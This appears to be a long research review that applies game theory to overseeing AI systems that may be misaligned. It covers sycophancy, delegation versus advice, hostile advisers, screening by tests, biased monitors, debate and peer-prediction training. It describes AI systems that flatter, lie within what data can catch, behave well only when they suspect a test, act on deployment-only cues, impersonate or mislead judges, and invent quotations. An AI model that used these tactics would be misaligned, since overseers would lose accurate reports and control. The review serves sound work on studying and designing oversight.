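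The difference in topic probably matters too. A person in a quarrel gives the AI only one side of the story, and Cheng and colleagues found that the sycophantic model was less likely to mention the other person's perspective. In Conlon and Schwardmann's tasks, the AI could draw on facts and arguments that didn't depend on the user's account. When an engineer asks whether her own design is safe, the AI may have to rely on her account if it can see only her description of the code, but not if it can see the code itself.

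### Could a model learn to flatter even if honesty earned more?

*Epistemic Traps* (Xu, Qu and colleagues, 2026) argues that sycophancy can persist even when people reward honesty more. In the paper's theory, the AI system chooses between agreeing with the user and giving an honest correction, based on which it believes people approve of more. But it wrongly assumes that the approval rates for agreement and honesty always add up to 100%, so it cannot represent a world in which people usually approve of both.

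Suppose people approve of 60% of agreeable answers and 80% of honest ones, but the system assumes that the two rates add up to 100%. If it always agrees, it gets 60% approval, infers that honesty would get only 40%, and keeps agreeing. If it is always honest, it gets 80% approval, infers that agreement would get only 20%, and stays honest. It settles on agreement if it starts by agreeing more than 75% of the time. A system that knew the true approval rates would always choose honesty.

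| Approval of agreement | Approval of honesty | What the system learns |
|---|---|---|
| 60% | 40% | To agree |
| 40% | 60% | To be honest |
| 60% | 80% | Either, depending on how it starts |
| 30% | 40% | To switch back and forth |

Honesty is the only long-run outcome if people approve of it more than half the time and approve of agreement less than half the time. By this account, a company that only raises the reward for honesty may not stop a model from being sycophantic, because the model rarely gives honest answers and so never learns from the higher reward. The company would also have to reduce approval of agreement. Xu and colleagues report that experiments on six families of language models matched the predicted pattern.

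The theory depends heavily on the assumed mistake. A training method that tried both kinds of answer often enough and compared their rewards directly would show that honesty earned more. The mistake also disappears when raters choose between an agreeable answer and an honest one, because the two shares then add up to 100%. The trap is therefore more likely where people approve or reject one answer at a time, for example with a thumbs-up button. Having raters choose between the two answers avoids the trap, but leads to honesty only if they prefer the honest answer more than half the time.

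## When is it better to delegate than to ask for advice?

When an adviser wants to sway or please the judge, she ends up knowing less than the adviser. She can use all of the adviser's knowledge by letting the adviser make the decision, which economists call delegation, but the adviser will then decide according to its own preferences.

*Imperfect Recall and AI Delegation* (Chen, Ghersengorin and Petersen, 2024) describes the standard model of delegation, which goes back to Bengt Holmström (1984). An agent knows the facts, but the judge does not. The judge knows the agent's preferences and has the right to decide, but she cannot pay the agent for good decisions. She can only choose which actions to permit, and the agent then takes the permitted action it likes best.

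*Authority and Communication in Organizations* (Dessein, 2002) compares delegation with cheap talk and shows that the judge does better by delegating as long as the conflict of interest is not too large relative to her uncertainty about the facts.

### How do delegation and advice compare when the bias is known?

Suppose again that θ is equally likely to be any value between 0 and 1, and that the AI system's preferred action is θ + b. Under full delegation it always chooses that action, so the judge's loss is b². With a bias of 1/20, the loss is 0.0025, compared with about 0.016 under the best possible advice. In the engineer's problem, where the code needs up to 80 hours of testing and the system would choose 4 hours too few, delegation reduces the typical error from about 10 hours to 4.

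In this example, delegation beats advice whenever advice conveys any information. The judge's loss from advice with N intervals is 1/(12N²) + b²(N² − 1)/3. Advice conveys information only if N is 2 or more, and then the second term alone is at least b², which is the judge's loss from delegation.

At a bias of 1/4, advice conveys no information, and the judge's expected loss from deciding alone is 0.083. Full delegation still gives a smaller loss, 0.0625. As in the server example, she can reduce the loss further by capping the choice at 1 − b, here 3/4. The cap takes effect when θ is above 1/2, which is half of cases. Her expected loss is 0.021 in that half and 0.0625 in the other, for an average of about 0.042.

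| Bias (b) | Best advice | Full delegation | Delegation with a cap of 1 − b |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.05 | 0.016 | 0.0025 | 0.0023 |
| 0.12 | 0.035 | 0.014 | 0.012 |
| 0.25 | 0.083 | 0.063 | 0.042 |
| 0.30 | 0.083 | 0.090 | 0.054 |
| 0.50 | 0.083 | 0.250 | 0.083 |

With a bias of 0.5, the best cap is 0.5. The system then always chooses 0.5, which is what the judge would have chosen without it.

Her uncertainty matters as much as the bias. If she already knew θ to within a range of 0.1, her expected loss from deciding alone would be only 0.0008, and delegating even to a system with a bias of 1/20 would be worse.

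Delegation has no such advantage when the answer is yes or no. If the engineer always follows the system's recommendation to approve or reject a change, the outcome is the same as if the system had decided. When she has good reason not to follow it, she does better by keeping the decision. The gains in the table come from decisions with many possible answers, such as how long to test.

For decisions of that kind, keeping a veto can hurt the judge. Dessein found that a veto usually leaves the judge worse off unless the conflict of interest is extreme. Suppose the system proposes a number of hours, and the engineer can veto the proposal and order the standard 40. If the code needs 38 hours, the system wants 34. If it proposed 34, the engineer would add back the 4-hour bias, infer that the code needs 38, and veto, because 40 is closer. The system would therefore propose just under 32, so that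 she infers a need of just under 36 and accepts. Without a veto, she would have got 34 hours, which is closer to what the code needs. If she learned to distrust low proposals, the system would exaggerate more.

A third party can also change whether delegating is better than asking for advice. Dessein found that the judge sometimes does best by handing the decision to an intermediary. In *Transfer of Authority within Bureaucracy*, a minister keeps the decision but hears from a junior official only through a senior official with the opposite bias. The senior official filters the junior's reports, which makes honesty easier to sustain, and for some biases this arrangement works better than delegation.

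### When does delegation become dangerous?

The table assumes that the judge knows the bias and that every error is the same modest size. Suppose the system has a bias of 1/20 with probability 99% and a bias of 2 with probability 1%. Under full delegation, the judge loses 4 whenever the bias is 2, which raises her expected loss to about 0.042. If the system only gave advice, the most it could do with the larger bias is name the highest of the three intervals, and the judge would respond with an action of about 0.73. Her expected loss from advice would barely change, at about 0.017. Advice is now better than full delegation because the judge still chooses the action, which limits her loss when the bias is large.

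A cap also limits the damage. If she permits no action above 0.95, her expected loss from delegation is only about 0.005. But this works because every action in the model is a number on a line, so one cap rules out every extreme action. A company that lets an AI system change its software cannot describe all the harmful changes so easily. If it cannot list them in advance, and there is no limit to the harm they could do, even a very small chance of severe misalignment can make advice the better choice.

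The judge also does worse when she doesn't know the direction of the bias. Suppose the system is equally likely to prefer actions that are 0.4 too high or 0.4 too low. Its average bias is zero, but full delegation gives her a loss of 0.16, almost twice her loss from deciding alone. She can limit the effect of either bias by permitting only actions between 0.4 and 0.6. This lowers her loss to 0.075, but the system then has so little freedom that she gains hardly anything from its knowledge.

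### How much should an overseer show an AI that may be hostile?

In *Friend or Foe*, the overseer limits what the AI can see instead of what it can do. She must decide which patients should receive a risky treatment. She gains 1 for each patient she treats who needs it, loses 1 for each she treats who doesn't, and gets 0 for each she leaves untreated. She knows from past data that 40% of patients need the treatment. Without further information she treats nobody, since most patients don't need it.

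She then gives the AI an attribute that 40% of patients have and asks how it relates to the need for treatment. The AI is either aligned and reports the truth, or hostile and does as much harm as it can without contradicting her data. In the best case, the patients with the attribute are exactly those who need treatment, the AI says so, and she gains 0.4 per patient on average. In the worst case, the same patients need treatment, but the AI claims that nobody with the attribute does and that two thirds of the others do. This matches her data, because two thirds of 60% is 40%. She treats the 60% without the attribute, none of whom need it, and loses 0.6 per patient on average.

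She can limit her losses by choosing a rarer attribute. Suppose it singles out 10% of patients. To get her to treat the other 90%, the AI would have to claim that at least half of them need it. That would be 45% of all patients, and she knows that only 40% need treatment. So a hostile AI can mislead her about at most 10% of patients, and she gains 0.1 at best and loses 0.1 at worst. Using the 40% attribute instead would raise her best case by 0.3 but lower her worst case by 0.5.

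The general result in *Friend or Foe* is that the overseer should reveal attributes that pick out rare groups with a high need for treatment and pool everybody else. If fewer than a third or more than two thirds of the patients in a group need treatment, giving the AI more discretion improves the best case and worsens the worst case at a constant rate. An overseer who takes a weighted average of the two cases therefore either trusts the AI completely with that group or gives it no information. When the share who need treatment is closer to half, a hostile AI has more ways to lie, and partial trust can be best.

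In an extension, the overseer can also limit how informative the attributes are. If few patients need treatment, her best choice depends on how much weight she gives to the worst case. She gives the AI no information if she puts enough weight on the worst case, and lets the attributes be as informative as possible if she puts enough on the best case. In between, she should choose attributes that can prove a patient needs treatment but can never prove that a patient doesn't.

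These results depend on reliable data about the overall rate, because without it the larger lies would go undetected. A software company may know from experience what share of ordinary changes need rework, but it has no such figure for a new kind of system.

### How far should a judge follow advice that may be a lie?

*Robust Trust* (Dworczak and Smolin, 2026) studies a judge who has information of her own and also hears from an adviser. The adviser reports truthfully with a known probability and may otherwise say anything. The paper looks for the rules that give the judge the highest expected payoff in the worst case. Every such rule has a "trust region" of beliefs. If taking the advice at face value would give her a belief inside the region, she does so. Otherwise she acts as if her belief were at the region's edge.

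Suppose half of all changes are sound, and the engineer has no information of her own. She again chooses the share a of users who get a change, and her loss is (a − θ)², where θ is 1 for a sound change and 0 for a faulty one. The adviser knows the chance that the change is sound, which is equally likely to be anywhere from 0% to 100%. The table shows how far she should trust the adviser's reports, and her expected loss if a misaligned adviser does as much harm as it can. Without advice, her expected loss would be 0.25.

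| Chance that the adviser is aligned | Reports to take at face value | Loss if she believes every report | Loss if she uses the trust region |
|---|---|---|---|
| 60% | 45% to 55% | 0.400 | 0.247 |
| 80% | 33% to 67% | 0.283 | 0.225 |
| 95% | 17% to 83% | 0.196 | 0.188 |
| 99% | 8% to 92% | 0.173 | 0.172 |

If the adviser is 80% likely to be aligned, believing everything it says is worse than ignoring it, but the trust region still makes its advice useful. When it reports 95%, she releases the change to 67% of users. The limit works because a misaligned adviser prefers extreme reports, which move her furthest, so those reports are less credible than moderate ones. In this example, the adviser is no use to her if it is less than 50% likely to be aligned. Dworczak and Smolin derive such thresholds more generally.

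The conference version of *Robust Trust* adds that the judge gains nothing by committing to her rule. In the example, 67% is also her correct estimate once she accounts for the share of extreme reports that are lies, so she has no reason to depart from the rule.

The rule is easy to apply if you know the probability that a given AI system is aligned, but nobody currently does. An engineer who estimated it at 99% when it was really 80% would believe almost every report, and a misaligned adviser could then leave her worse off than if she had received no advice.

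### Can tests reveal a system that does not recognise them?

Tests could help estimate that probability, but a misaligned system that recognises a test can behave well until it is in use. Chen and colleagues ask what an overseer can learn if the system cannot distinguish tests from real use.

In this model, the person deciding whether to deploy an AI system can neither restrict its actions nor punish it. She runs N tests before she decides, and in each one the system takes either a good or a bad action. The system cannot tell a test from the real task, and it remembers nothing between tests because she can run a fresh copy each time. If she deploys it, she gains G from the good action and loses 1 from the bad one. If she does not, both she and the system get zero. An aligned system has the same payoffs as she does. A misaligned one gains R from the bad action in deployment and loses 1 from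 the good one, so it would rather not be deployed than take the good action.

A misaligned system therefore faces a dilemma. If it always behaves badly, it fails the tests. If it always behaves well, it passes but gains nothing from deployment. Since it cannot tell the episodes apart, the best it can do is behave well with the same probability each time. If she requires a good action in every test, that probability is

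N/(N + 1) × R/(R + 1)

With R = 1, the system behaves well 25% of the time when there is one test and about 45% of the time when there are ten, but its chance of passing every test falls from 25% to less than 0.04%. With enough tests, any misaligned system is almost certain to be caught, which Chen and colleagues call screening.

If R is greater than 1/G, she can do even better by deploying misaligned systems that behave well often enough. With R = 4, a misaligned system will accept deployment as long as it takes the good action no more than 80% of the time. Suppose G = 1 and she commits to deploying any system that behaves well in at least 79% of a very large number of tests. A misaligned system will then behave well slightly more than 79% of the time, in the tests and afterwards, and she gains almost 0.6 on average from using it.

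That second strategy requires commitment. If the overseer could decide after the tests and expected to gain from deploying a system she knew to be misaligned, she would deploy it whatever it had done, so it would have no reason to behave well. Screening works without commitment, but only if the system loses its memory. An overseer could instead keep a system with a normal memory uncertain about whether it was being tested by choosing the number of tests at random, but without commitment those tests would be useless. After the last possible test, the system would know that it was in deployment and behave badly. The overseer would foresee this, and a good record so far would not make her more confident that the system was aligned.

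Studies of evaluation transcripts cited by Bergemann and colleagues suggest that real systems may pick up clues about whether they are being tested. Chen and colleagues prove that screening still works with imperfect clues, provided every clue that can appear in deployment also appears regularly in tests. A single clue that appears only in deployment, such as a payment that really clears or a database too large to copy, would defeat screening, because the system could behave badly only when it saw that clue. The model also assumes that the overseer recognises a bad action when she sees it. An engineer who could not spot a subtle fault in a test would count it as good behaviour.

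### What if the monitor is biased too?

An overseer who cannot judge a strong AI system herself may leave its control to a weaker one. Bergemann and colleagues analyse this with the same quadratic payoffs. The strong system, called the actor, knows θ and has a bias b. The weak system, called the monitor, doesn't know θ but can observe b. It has a bias of its own, w, which the human knows. The human gives the monitor one of three powers:

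- Approval. It either lets the actor do as it likes or imposes the default action of 1/2.
- Permission sets. It chooses which actions the actor may take.
- Reward design. It chooses how the actor's reward depends on its action.

More power always helps the monitor, but it may not help the human. Suppose w = 0.1, and the actor has a bias of 0.3 with probability p and no bias otherwise.

When the monitor has the power of approval, it never rejects the actor in this example, because even the biased actor ends up only 0.2 from what the monitor wants, and the default is usually further away. The human therefore loses 0.09 whenever the actor is biased, or 0.09p on average.

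If the monitor chooses permission sets, it caps a biased actor's action at 0.9. The human would prefer a cap of 0.7, but 0.9 still reduces the human's loss from 0.09 to about 0.063. When the actor is unbiased, the monitor forbids actions below 0.2 because it prefers higher actions than the human does, which raises the human's loss by about 0.003.

If the monitor designs the actor's rewards, it can replace the actor's bias, b, with its own, w. It subtracts 2(b − w)a from the actor's payoff, where a is the actor's action. When w = 0.1, the actor then chooses θ + 0.1 whatever the value of b, so the human always loses 0.01.

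| Chance that the actor is biased (p) | Approval | Permission sets | Reward design |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5% | 0.0045 | 0.0057 | 0.0100 |
| 10% | 0.0090 | 0.0087 | 0.0100 |
| 20% | 0.0180 | 0.0148 | 0.0100 |

Approval is best for the human if p is below about 0.09, permission sets are best from there up to about 0.12, and reward design is best above that. Even in their narrow range, permission sets cut the loss by at most about 6% compared with the better of the other two. The human therefore mainly chooses between tolerating an actor that is occasionally biased and accepting the monitor's smaller bias every time. The less biased the monitor is, the more power the human should give it. With w = 0.05, the loss from reward design would be only 0.0025, and reward design would already be best at p = 0.05.

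Bergemann and colleagues show that the human can do better than with any of these by restricting the monitor to a menu of reward schedules. Each schedule corresponds to a possible report of the actor's bias and cancels exactly that bias. If the monitor reports truthfully, the actor chooses θ and the human loses nothing.

A monitor with w = 0.1 would like to understate the actor's bias by 0.1, so that the actor would choose θ + 0.1. The menu deters this by permitting two actions far outside the normal range, such as 1.6 and −0.6, and rewarding them just enough that an actor with some bias left over will take one of them when θ is close to 1 or 0. If the monitor understates the bias by 0.1, the actor chooses 1.6 whenever θ is above 0.9. The monitor gets its favorite action in the other 90% of cases, but its expected loss still rises from 0.01 to about 0.03, so it does better to tell the truth.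 The human only needs to know an upper limit on the size of the monitor's bias, and has to make the two outside actions more extreme if that limit is higher.

This scheme assumes that the monitor sees the actor's bias exactly and that the actor responds exactly to its reward. Suppose the monitor honestly reports its best estimate, which is off by 0.05 in either direction. The actor then takes an absurd action in 5% of cases, and the human loses about 0.022. With ordinary reward design, the same errors would cause an average loss of 0.0125. The menu is therefore a poor choice unless the monitor can measure bias very precisely. The human must also be able to survive the absurd actions, since an error by the monitor can trigger them.

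### Does delegation require near-perfect alignment?

*A Decision-Theoretic Approach for Managing Misalignment* (Herrmann, Qian and colleagues, 2025) proves that a person should be willing to hand an AI system every decision in a very broad class only if the system is almost perfectly aligned with her. This means that once she knew the system's beliefs and values, she would agree with its preferences between any two actions.

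The requirement is so strict because a single exception violates it. If she and the system would rank some pair of actions differently, she would rather make the choice between those two herself. A system with a bias of 1/20 fails for this reason, even though her loss from delegating to it in the quadratic example is less than a sixth of her loss from taking its advice. The theorem rules out a promise to delegate every decision, but it doesn't show that delegating to an imperfect system leads to bad results on average.

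Herrmann and colleagues accept this and argue that delegation in a limited domain can make sense despite serious misalignment. Whether it does depends on how much the system's knowledge is worth. In one of their examples, Alice can open a box that is equally likely to contain −5, 3 or 8, and she keeps whatever is inside. If she decides for herself, she always opens it and gets 2 on average. Before deciding for her, Bob learns one value that the box does not contain. If he shared her payoffs, she would get about 2.33 on average. But he is equally likely to value opening the box at 4 more or 3 less than she does, so his choices give her only about 1.92. His knowledge would raise her average by 0.33, but his misalignment lowers it by 0.42, so she should decide for herself.

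A third consideration is reach, Herrmann and colleagues' term for the decisions an agent can access. Suppose Alice has access to only three boxes, worth 2, 0 and −1.67 on average, while Bob has access to those and two others, worth 2.5 and 5. Each of them faces one of their available boxes at random and opens it unless its average value is negative. Bob gains 1.9 on average and Alice about 0.67, even though they have the same beliefs and values. She would gain by delegating to him even if he kept 1 each time. But greater reach can also make delegation worse, because the additional options may include much more harmful ones.

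The case for limited delegation also weakens as the system's reach grows. It is convincing when an overseer can keep the system within the domain she has assessed, for example by letting it decide how long to run tests but not what to release. It is much weaker when the system has broad access to a company's computers, because the system may then face decisions that nobody considered when granting the access. The more such decisions it faces, the closer the overseer comes to universal delegation, which the theorem gives her reason to avoid.

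Herrmann and colleagues suggest that an overseer could learn when to delegate and when to ask for advice by repeatedly trying both and comparing the results. In preliminary simulations, a standard learning method converged on the best policy. They add that trial and error becomes less useful as the stakes rise. An engineer can let a system set the testing hours for a hundred small changes and count the faults that get through, but she cannot learn this way when the first bad outcome would be a disaster.

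## Do trained models play the truthful equilibrium?

An equilibrium result describes players who already choose their best strategies. Training only makes a model a little more likely to repeat whatever earned a higher reward. A proof that honesty is an equilibrium therefore predicts what a trained model will do only if all of the following hold:

- The model pursues the game's payoff. A debater with a hidden aim can win its debates and still slant its evidence, as in Holland and colleagues' example of the unsafe bridge.
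- Training finds an equilibrium. A model that keeps adapting may instead move in cycles, like the adviser in *The Algorithmic Advantage* when its preferences differ from the judge's.
- The equilibrium is the truthful one. Cheap talk, for example, also has one that tells the judge nothing.
- The behaviour persists outside training. A model that recognises tests can be honest in them and dishonest in use.

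### Why do some guarantees ask less of training?

Li and colleagues' protocol makes honesty a dominant strategy, meaning the best choice whatever the other player does. Prover-estimator debate has only a Stackelberg guarantee, because the critic may need a different strategy for each dishonest builder.

Suppose a builder can hide a fault in the code or in the settings, and a critic can learn to look in either place. The table shows how often three critics would find the fault.

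| Where the builder hides the fault | Critic trained to search the code | Critic trained to search the settings | Critic that tosses a coin |
|---|---|---|---|
| Code | 90% | 10% | 50% |
| Settings | 10% | 90% | 50% |

A specialised critic that keeps up with the builder finds 90% of the faults. If the builder always adapts first, the critic finds only 10%, and training rewards the builder for hiding faults. The critic that tosses a coin finds half the faults at every stage. If the builder gets more reward for honesty at that detection rate, training pushes it towards honesty throughout.

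Under a Stackelberg guarantee, trainers can give the critic extra training whenever the builder changes, but they then have to judge when the critic has caught up. They don't have to make that judgement if the guarantee rests on a dominant strategy.

Proofs that play converges offer only limited reassurance. *Towards a Theory of Learnability via Debate* (Lechner, Pathak et al., 2026) describes two earlier analyses in which the debaters' average play approaches an equilibrium. But a company would normally deploy the latest version of a model, not an average of all its versions. In rock-paper-scissors, a player who cycles through the three moves uses each a third of the time, as in equilibrium, but loses every round to an opponent who has noticed the cycle.

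### What if training changes what the sender wants?

Bergemann and colleagues write an agent's payoff as u + R, where u is its own preference and R is the reward the designer sets. The designer can make R large enough to cancel u. In one of their examples, the designer rewards each agent for accurate reports about the others, which gets every agent to reveal its type, and then offsets each agent's preference. If the agents hold distinct beliefs about one another, the designer can achieve any outcome. They present this as a benchmark.

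Such a reward offsets the agent's preference without changing it, but training can replace the preference. Suppose a system values calling faulty code safe at 1, and the designer gives a reward of 0.3 for an honest report. An economic agent with a fixed preference would lie, since 1 is more than 0.3. Training depends only on the 0.3. If the system is honest in some episodes, training makes honesty more common in later ones, and the original preference may eventually stop affecting what the system does. Trainers may therefore need much smaller rewards than an employer would.

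But training can only reinforce behaviour that occurs. If the system never gives an honest report about faulty code, it never receives the 0.3. A system that understood this might avoid honest reports to keep its preference.

The effects also differ once rewards stop. An employee who is honest only for a bonus has no reason to stay honest without it, while a model with fixed weights keeps the habits it learned in training. It may be in the habit of being honest in general, or only when somebody is likely to check. If somebody checks every report in training, both habits receive the same reward.

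### What has training against a judge taught models?

Early experiments tested parts of this problem. Li and colleagues report that Anil and colleagues (2021) and *Neural Interactive Proofs* adapted single-prover proofs to verify an AI system's output, and that Kirchner and colleagues used them to make solutions easier to follow. In *Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF*, Wen and colleagues (2024) showed that training on human feedback can reward convincing but wrong answers. Arnesen and colleagues found that training debaters against copies of themselves improved the judge's accuracy. But the debaters had to defend assigned answers, so the experiment did not test whether debate would make a model's own answers more accurate.

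Researchers have often tried related methods in mathematics. Li and colleagues cite large-scale training by Shao and colleagues (2025), in which one model criticises a proof and another criticises that criticism.

In *Debate Training Reduces Reward Hacking in RLAIF*, researchers at Google DeepMind let the model choose its own answers to problems like those in a contest for strong American school students. They used the known answers only to measure accuracy. A single model of the Gemini 2.5 Flash class learned to write solutions as "Alice" and critiques as "Bob". The judge, a weaker model called Gemini 2.5 Flash Lite, stayed fixed during training. It voted eight times on whether Alice's final answer was right. If six votes went to Alice, she earned 0.75 and Bob earned 0.25.

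The DeepMind team compared this with training Alice alone against the same judge, and with rewarding her directly for correct answers. The table shows accuracy on problems the model had not seen in training.

| How Alice earned her reward | Highest accuracy | What happened with further training |
|---|---|---|
| The judge read only her solution | 72.6% | Accuracy fell |
| The judge also read Bob's critique | 74.7% | Accuracy held |
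| Her answer matched the answer key | 77.3% | Accuracy levelled off |

Debate thus closed about 45% of the gap between the judge's rewards and the answer key. The gain of two percentage points is modest. It matters more that accuracy did not fall, because trainers without an answer key could not tell when accuracy had peaked and so would not know when to stop training.

When Alice trained alone, she learned to exploit the judge. About 30% of the way through training, about 90% of her solutions contained remarks posing as the judge or Bob. The judge's explanations shrank from about 3,000 words to 500 and became more superficial. In debate, Alice did not develop these habits, although she still took shortcuts and sometimes declared a problem flawed.

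Elasky and colleagues found that, without training, debate helps only if the critic is already better than the judge. In the DeepMind experiment, the model began slightly worse than the judge at solving the problems and overtook it during training. Training Bob together with Alice also seems to have mattered, because in preliminary tests, adding a critic that did not learn worked no better than training Alice alone.

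### Did the debaters reach an equilibrium?

The DeepMind team tested this by matching each version of Alice with versions of Bob from slightly earlier and slightly later in training. If Bob was still learning, a later Bob should beat the same Alice more often. Bob improved during roughly the first 25% of training and Alice during roughly the first 40%. After that, neither improved consistently, and the team saw no clear cycles.

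This is good evidence that play had settled, but not that each side was playing its best possible strategy. The test only compared versions about 5% of training apart, so it could not rule out a very different strategy that would win more. In a separate experiment with known answers, Bob learned to tell right solutions from wrong ones much faster than he learned to convince the judge of the correct verdict.

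Bob did not become honest either. Some versions of his instructions told him to confirm correct solutions, and others told him to argue against every solution, but after training he behaved the same way under both. He often conceded early on but rarely did so later, and he complained about details such as whether a problem meant real or complex numbers. His reward explains this, because conceding when Alice was right could only reduce his share of the votes. Only Alice could gain from honesty, and only to the extent that the judge could tell good objections from bad ones.

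Bob also exploited the judge when he could. In early runs without a word limit, he wrote longer and longer critiques and won on almost every problem. A limit of up to 150 words prevented this but made subtle errors harder to explain. The DeepMind team think a debater will exploit the judge unless the rules restrict the players. They cite a similar experiment on easier problems by Wells and colleagues (2026), in which solutions became more accurate while the critic learned to mislead the judge with spurious objections.

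A weaker judge made the debates worse. When the judge had no private reasoning and had to reply in fewer than 50 words, Bob routinely invented quotations from Alice's solution, even though the judge had the solution and could have checked them. If a judge doesn't check verifiable evidence, that evidence is no better than cheap talk. Giving Alice a rebuttal brought her accuracy almost back to its level with the stronger judge, but she too turned to capital letters and accusations. Debate can therefore make answers more accurate without making the debaters honest.

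The team also had the judge choose between two solutions. Alice learned to exploit this judge faster than one that saw a single solution, because the judge's choice depended on more than correctness. Choosing between two answers may avoid the problem that Xu and colleagues describe, but it doesn't make a weak judge reliable.

In another test, instructions told Alice to give wrong answers. Her accuracy started much lower but recovered to about the usual peak, with or without a critic. One early response contained the words "Wait, I was supposed to give a wrong answer". Training had overridden the instruction because correct answers received more reward. The team call this a relatively mild test. An instruction is easier to remove than a learned preference, and this Alice did not try to protect the instruction.

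All these results come from problems with a single correct answer. Accuracy carried over to new problems of the same kind, and the gap in reward between old and new problems was smaller with the judge than with the answer key, for reasons the team do not yet understand. The good behaviour would have to carry over much further to work on problems for which nobody has an answer key.

### Can models keep one another honest?

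Peer prediction replaces the judge's opinion with a comparison between answers. Qiu, Carroll and Allen (2026), in *Truthfulness Despite Weak Supervision*, score an answer by how much it helps a third model, the expert, predict what another participant said. Let A be the answer to be scored and B the other participant's answer. The score is

log P(B | A) − log P(B)

where both probabilities come from the expert.

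Suppose sound and faulty changes are equally common, and two reviewers each read a change correctly 80% of the time, independently. Their honest reports agree 68% of the time. The expert knows this, so when the first reviewer says "faulty", the expert raises the estimated chance that the second will say the same from 50% to 68%. With natural logarithms, the first reviewer earns 0.31 if the reports match and −0.45 if they don't.

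| What the first reviewer does | Average score if the second is honest |
|---|---|
| Reports what it saw | 0.07 |
| Always says "sound" | −0.07 |
| Reports the opposite of what it saw | −0.21 |

Honesty is best here even though nobody learns the truth about the change. But if both reviewers report the opposite of what they saw, they still agree 68% of the time and each again earns 0.07. Qiu and colleagues prove that no equilibrium has a higher payoff than the honest one, but this doesn't rule out others with the same payoff.

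The expert also has to keep learning how the reviewers report. If both reviewers always say "sound", an expert that has learned this can predict the second report without the first, so the score is zero. An expert that still assumes honest reports would give each reviewer 0.31, far more than honesty earns. Qiu and colleagues acknowledge that their theorems cover a participant who deceives alone, not participants who collude.

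In their training experiment, Qiu and colleagues first taught a model with 8 billion parameters to deceive, using 50,000 false answers. They then used an expert model with 135 million parameters to score answers from four copies of the original model, only one of which was told to deceive. Training the deceptive model on 120,000 pairs of high- and low-scoring answers restored most of its lost accuracy. This worked better than training it on the verdicts of a judge model with 7 billion parameters, about 50 times the expert's size.

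Peer prediction also worked when the models were more than 100 times the size of the expert. By contrast, a judge's scores predicted honesty worse than guessing when deceptive models were 5 to 20 times the judge's size.

These results are striking for such a small expert, but most of the participants were honest, and the researchers collected the pairs before training began, so the models could not adapt to one another's answers. The experiment shows that the score can pick out honest answers in a mostly honest group, but it did not test whether models that trained together would stay honest. Reviewers who share a mistaken belief would also earn good scores for reporting it.

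### Do language models behave as persuasion theory predicts?

Language models can also play the economic games directly. *Towards Strategic Persuasion with Language Models* reports that stronger models moved a receiver's opinion further, and that what they revealed fitted the theory of Bayesian persuasion. After training with reinforcement learning, a sender with 3 billion parameters became about as persuasive as much larger models, and its skill carried over to other receivers.

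The sender was rewarded for changing the receiver's stance, regardless of the facts. The receiver, another language model, stayed fixed during training, so the sender may have learned only what works on a judge that never adapts. To check whether the receiver was a plausible stand-in for a person, 45 people read 149 transcripts. Their ratings suggested that it changed its beliefs in reasonable directions and by reasonable amounts. This supports using it as a receiver, but doesn't show how much the trained sender would change people's beliefs.

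In *Make an Offer They Can't Refuse* (He, Liu and colleagues, 2025), the persuader states its rule in the conversation. For example, a car dealer might say that when a car is bad, they tell the truth 20% of the time and lie otherwise. The persuader then works through what the buyer should conclude. The table shows how often other language models accepted the persuader's proposal in 100 test scenarios.

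| Persuader | Simple persuasion | Stated rule with calculations |
|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-V3.1 | 58% | 98% |
| GPT-5 | 63% | 98% |
| Qwen3-0.6B | 55% | 51% |
| Qwen3-0.6B after training on DeepSeek's successes | 58% | 95% |

Both sides in these tests had information about the payoffs. When they had to work out the payoffs and starting beliefs from the story alone, DeepSeek succeeded 87% of the time with calculations and 84% without. Explaining the same reasoning in everyday language raised its success rate to 96%.

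The theory gives a judge no reason to trust a rule merely because the sender has stated it. Suppose 45% of cars are good, and a buyer wants at least an even chance of a good one. If the dealer really lies about 80% of bad cars, a car it calls good has a 51% chance of being good, so the buyer should accept. If it lies about all of them, the chance is only 45%. Nothing in the conversation holds the dealer to 80%, so its stated rule is cheap talk. The high acceptance rates suggest that the buyer models treated the rule as a commitment.

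The models were therefore probably too trusting, like many of the people in Jin et al.'s experiment. He et al. also found that small models tended to accept too readily, while larger ones were more likely to reject ordinary persuasion.

A sender's departures from theory can help the judge. In the cheap-talk example with a bias of 1/20, a model that always reported the exact number would tell the judge far more than the three vague messages of the best equilibrium. A model that volunteered bad test results to a trusting engineer would also reveal more than disclosure theory predicts. The payoffs in these games discourage such honesty, so it would have to come from the model's other training, and further training for persuasion could remove it.

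### Can debaters learn the truth from verdicts alone?

Most theories of debate assume that the debaters know how the judge will decide. Lechner and colleagues ask what happens when debaters have to learn this from experience. In each round, the builder gives an answer, the two sides argue, and the judge announces a verdict. The debaters never see the correct answer.

Suppose that in every round the builder must say whether the same program is safe and cite one of two logs. If it cites the decisive log, the judge gives the right verdict whatever the critic says. Otherwise, the judge believes the critic. The debaters don't know which log is decisive or whether the program is safe. The builder starts with a random answer and log, keeps them as long as it wins, and tries another combination when it loses.

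If the critic always agrees with the builder, there is a 1/4 chance that the builder starts with the wrong answer and the wrong log. If it does, it wins every round and never changes its answer. Over 1,000 rounds, the debaters make at least 250 mistakes on average. If the critic always disagrees, the builder loses until it finds the right combination, and the average number of mistakes is at most 1.5.

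Lechner and colleagues show that a critic who tries to minimise its losses in the worst case has no reason to disagree, because in the worst case the builder has an unbeatable argument in every round and every critic loses. They propose minimising regret instead, which counts only the losses that the critic could have avoided. The number of wrong answers is then never more than the two debaters' combined regret.

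Real training rewards actual wins, so a trained critic will probably learn to disagree without this change. Bob did, even when instructed to confirm correct solutions. The example still shows why trainers should worry when a critic concedes easily, since the builder may be winning often only because the critic isn't testing its answers.

Even regret can be too lenient a standard. In another example, the debaters know the right answer to every question but one. On the questions they know, they cannot predict which argument will convince the judge, so no builder can guarantee losing fewer than half of its rounds. A builder can still meet the standard while getting the remaining question wrong half of the time, however often it comes up. If the debaters cooperated, they would learn the answer from the judge's first verdict on it and make at most one mistake.

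Lechner and colleagues conclude that cooperative training deserves more attention. However, cooperation in their model means that both debaters want to find the truth. An overseer who could rely on debaters to want this would need debate much less.

Wrong verdicts do more damage here than in ordinary learning, where the learner sees the correct answer afterwards. Suppose the right answer is always the same, but for each question one of the four possible pairs of arguments misleads the judge. If the judge is otherwise reliable, cooperative debaters can expect fewer than 9 mistakes, however long they continue. Now suppose the judge also gets the verdict wrong, whatever the arguments, in a random third of the first 3,000 rounds. In those 3,000 rounds its verdicts are right only half the time, since 2/3 × 3/4 = 1/2, so the debaters learn nothing from them. The roughly 1,000 random errors lead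 to at least 1,500 wrong answers on average.

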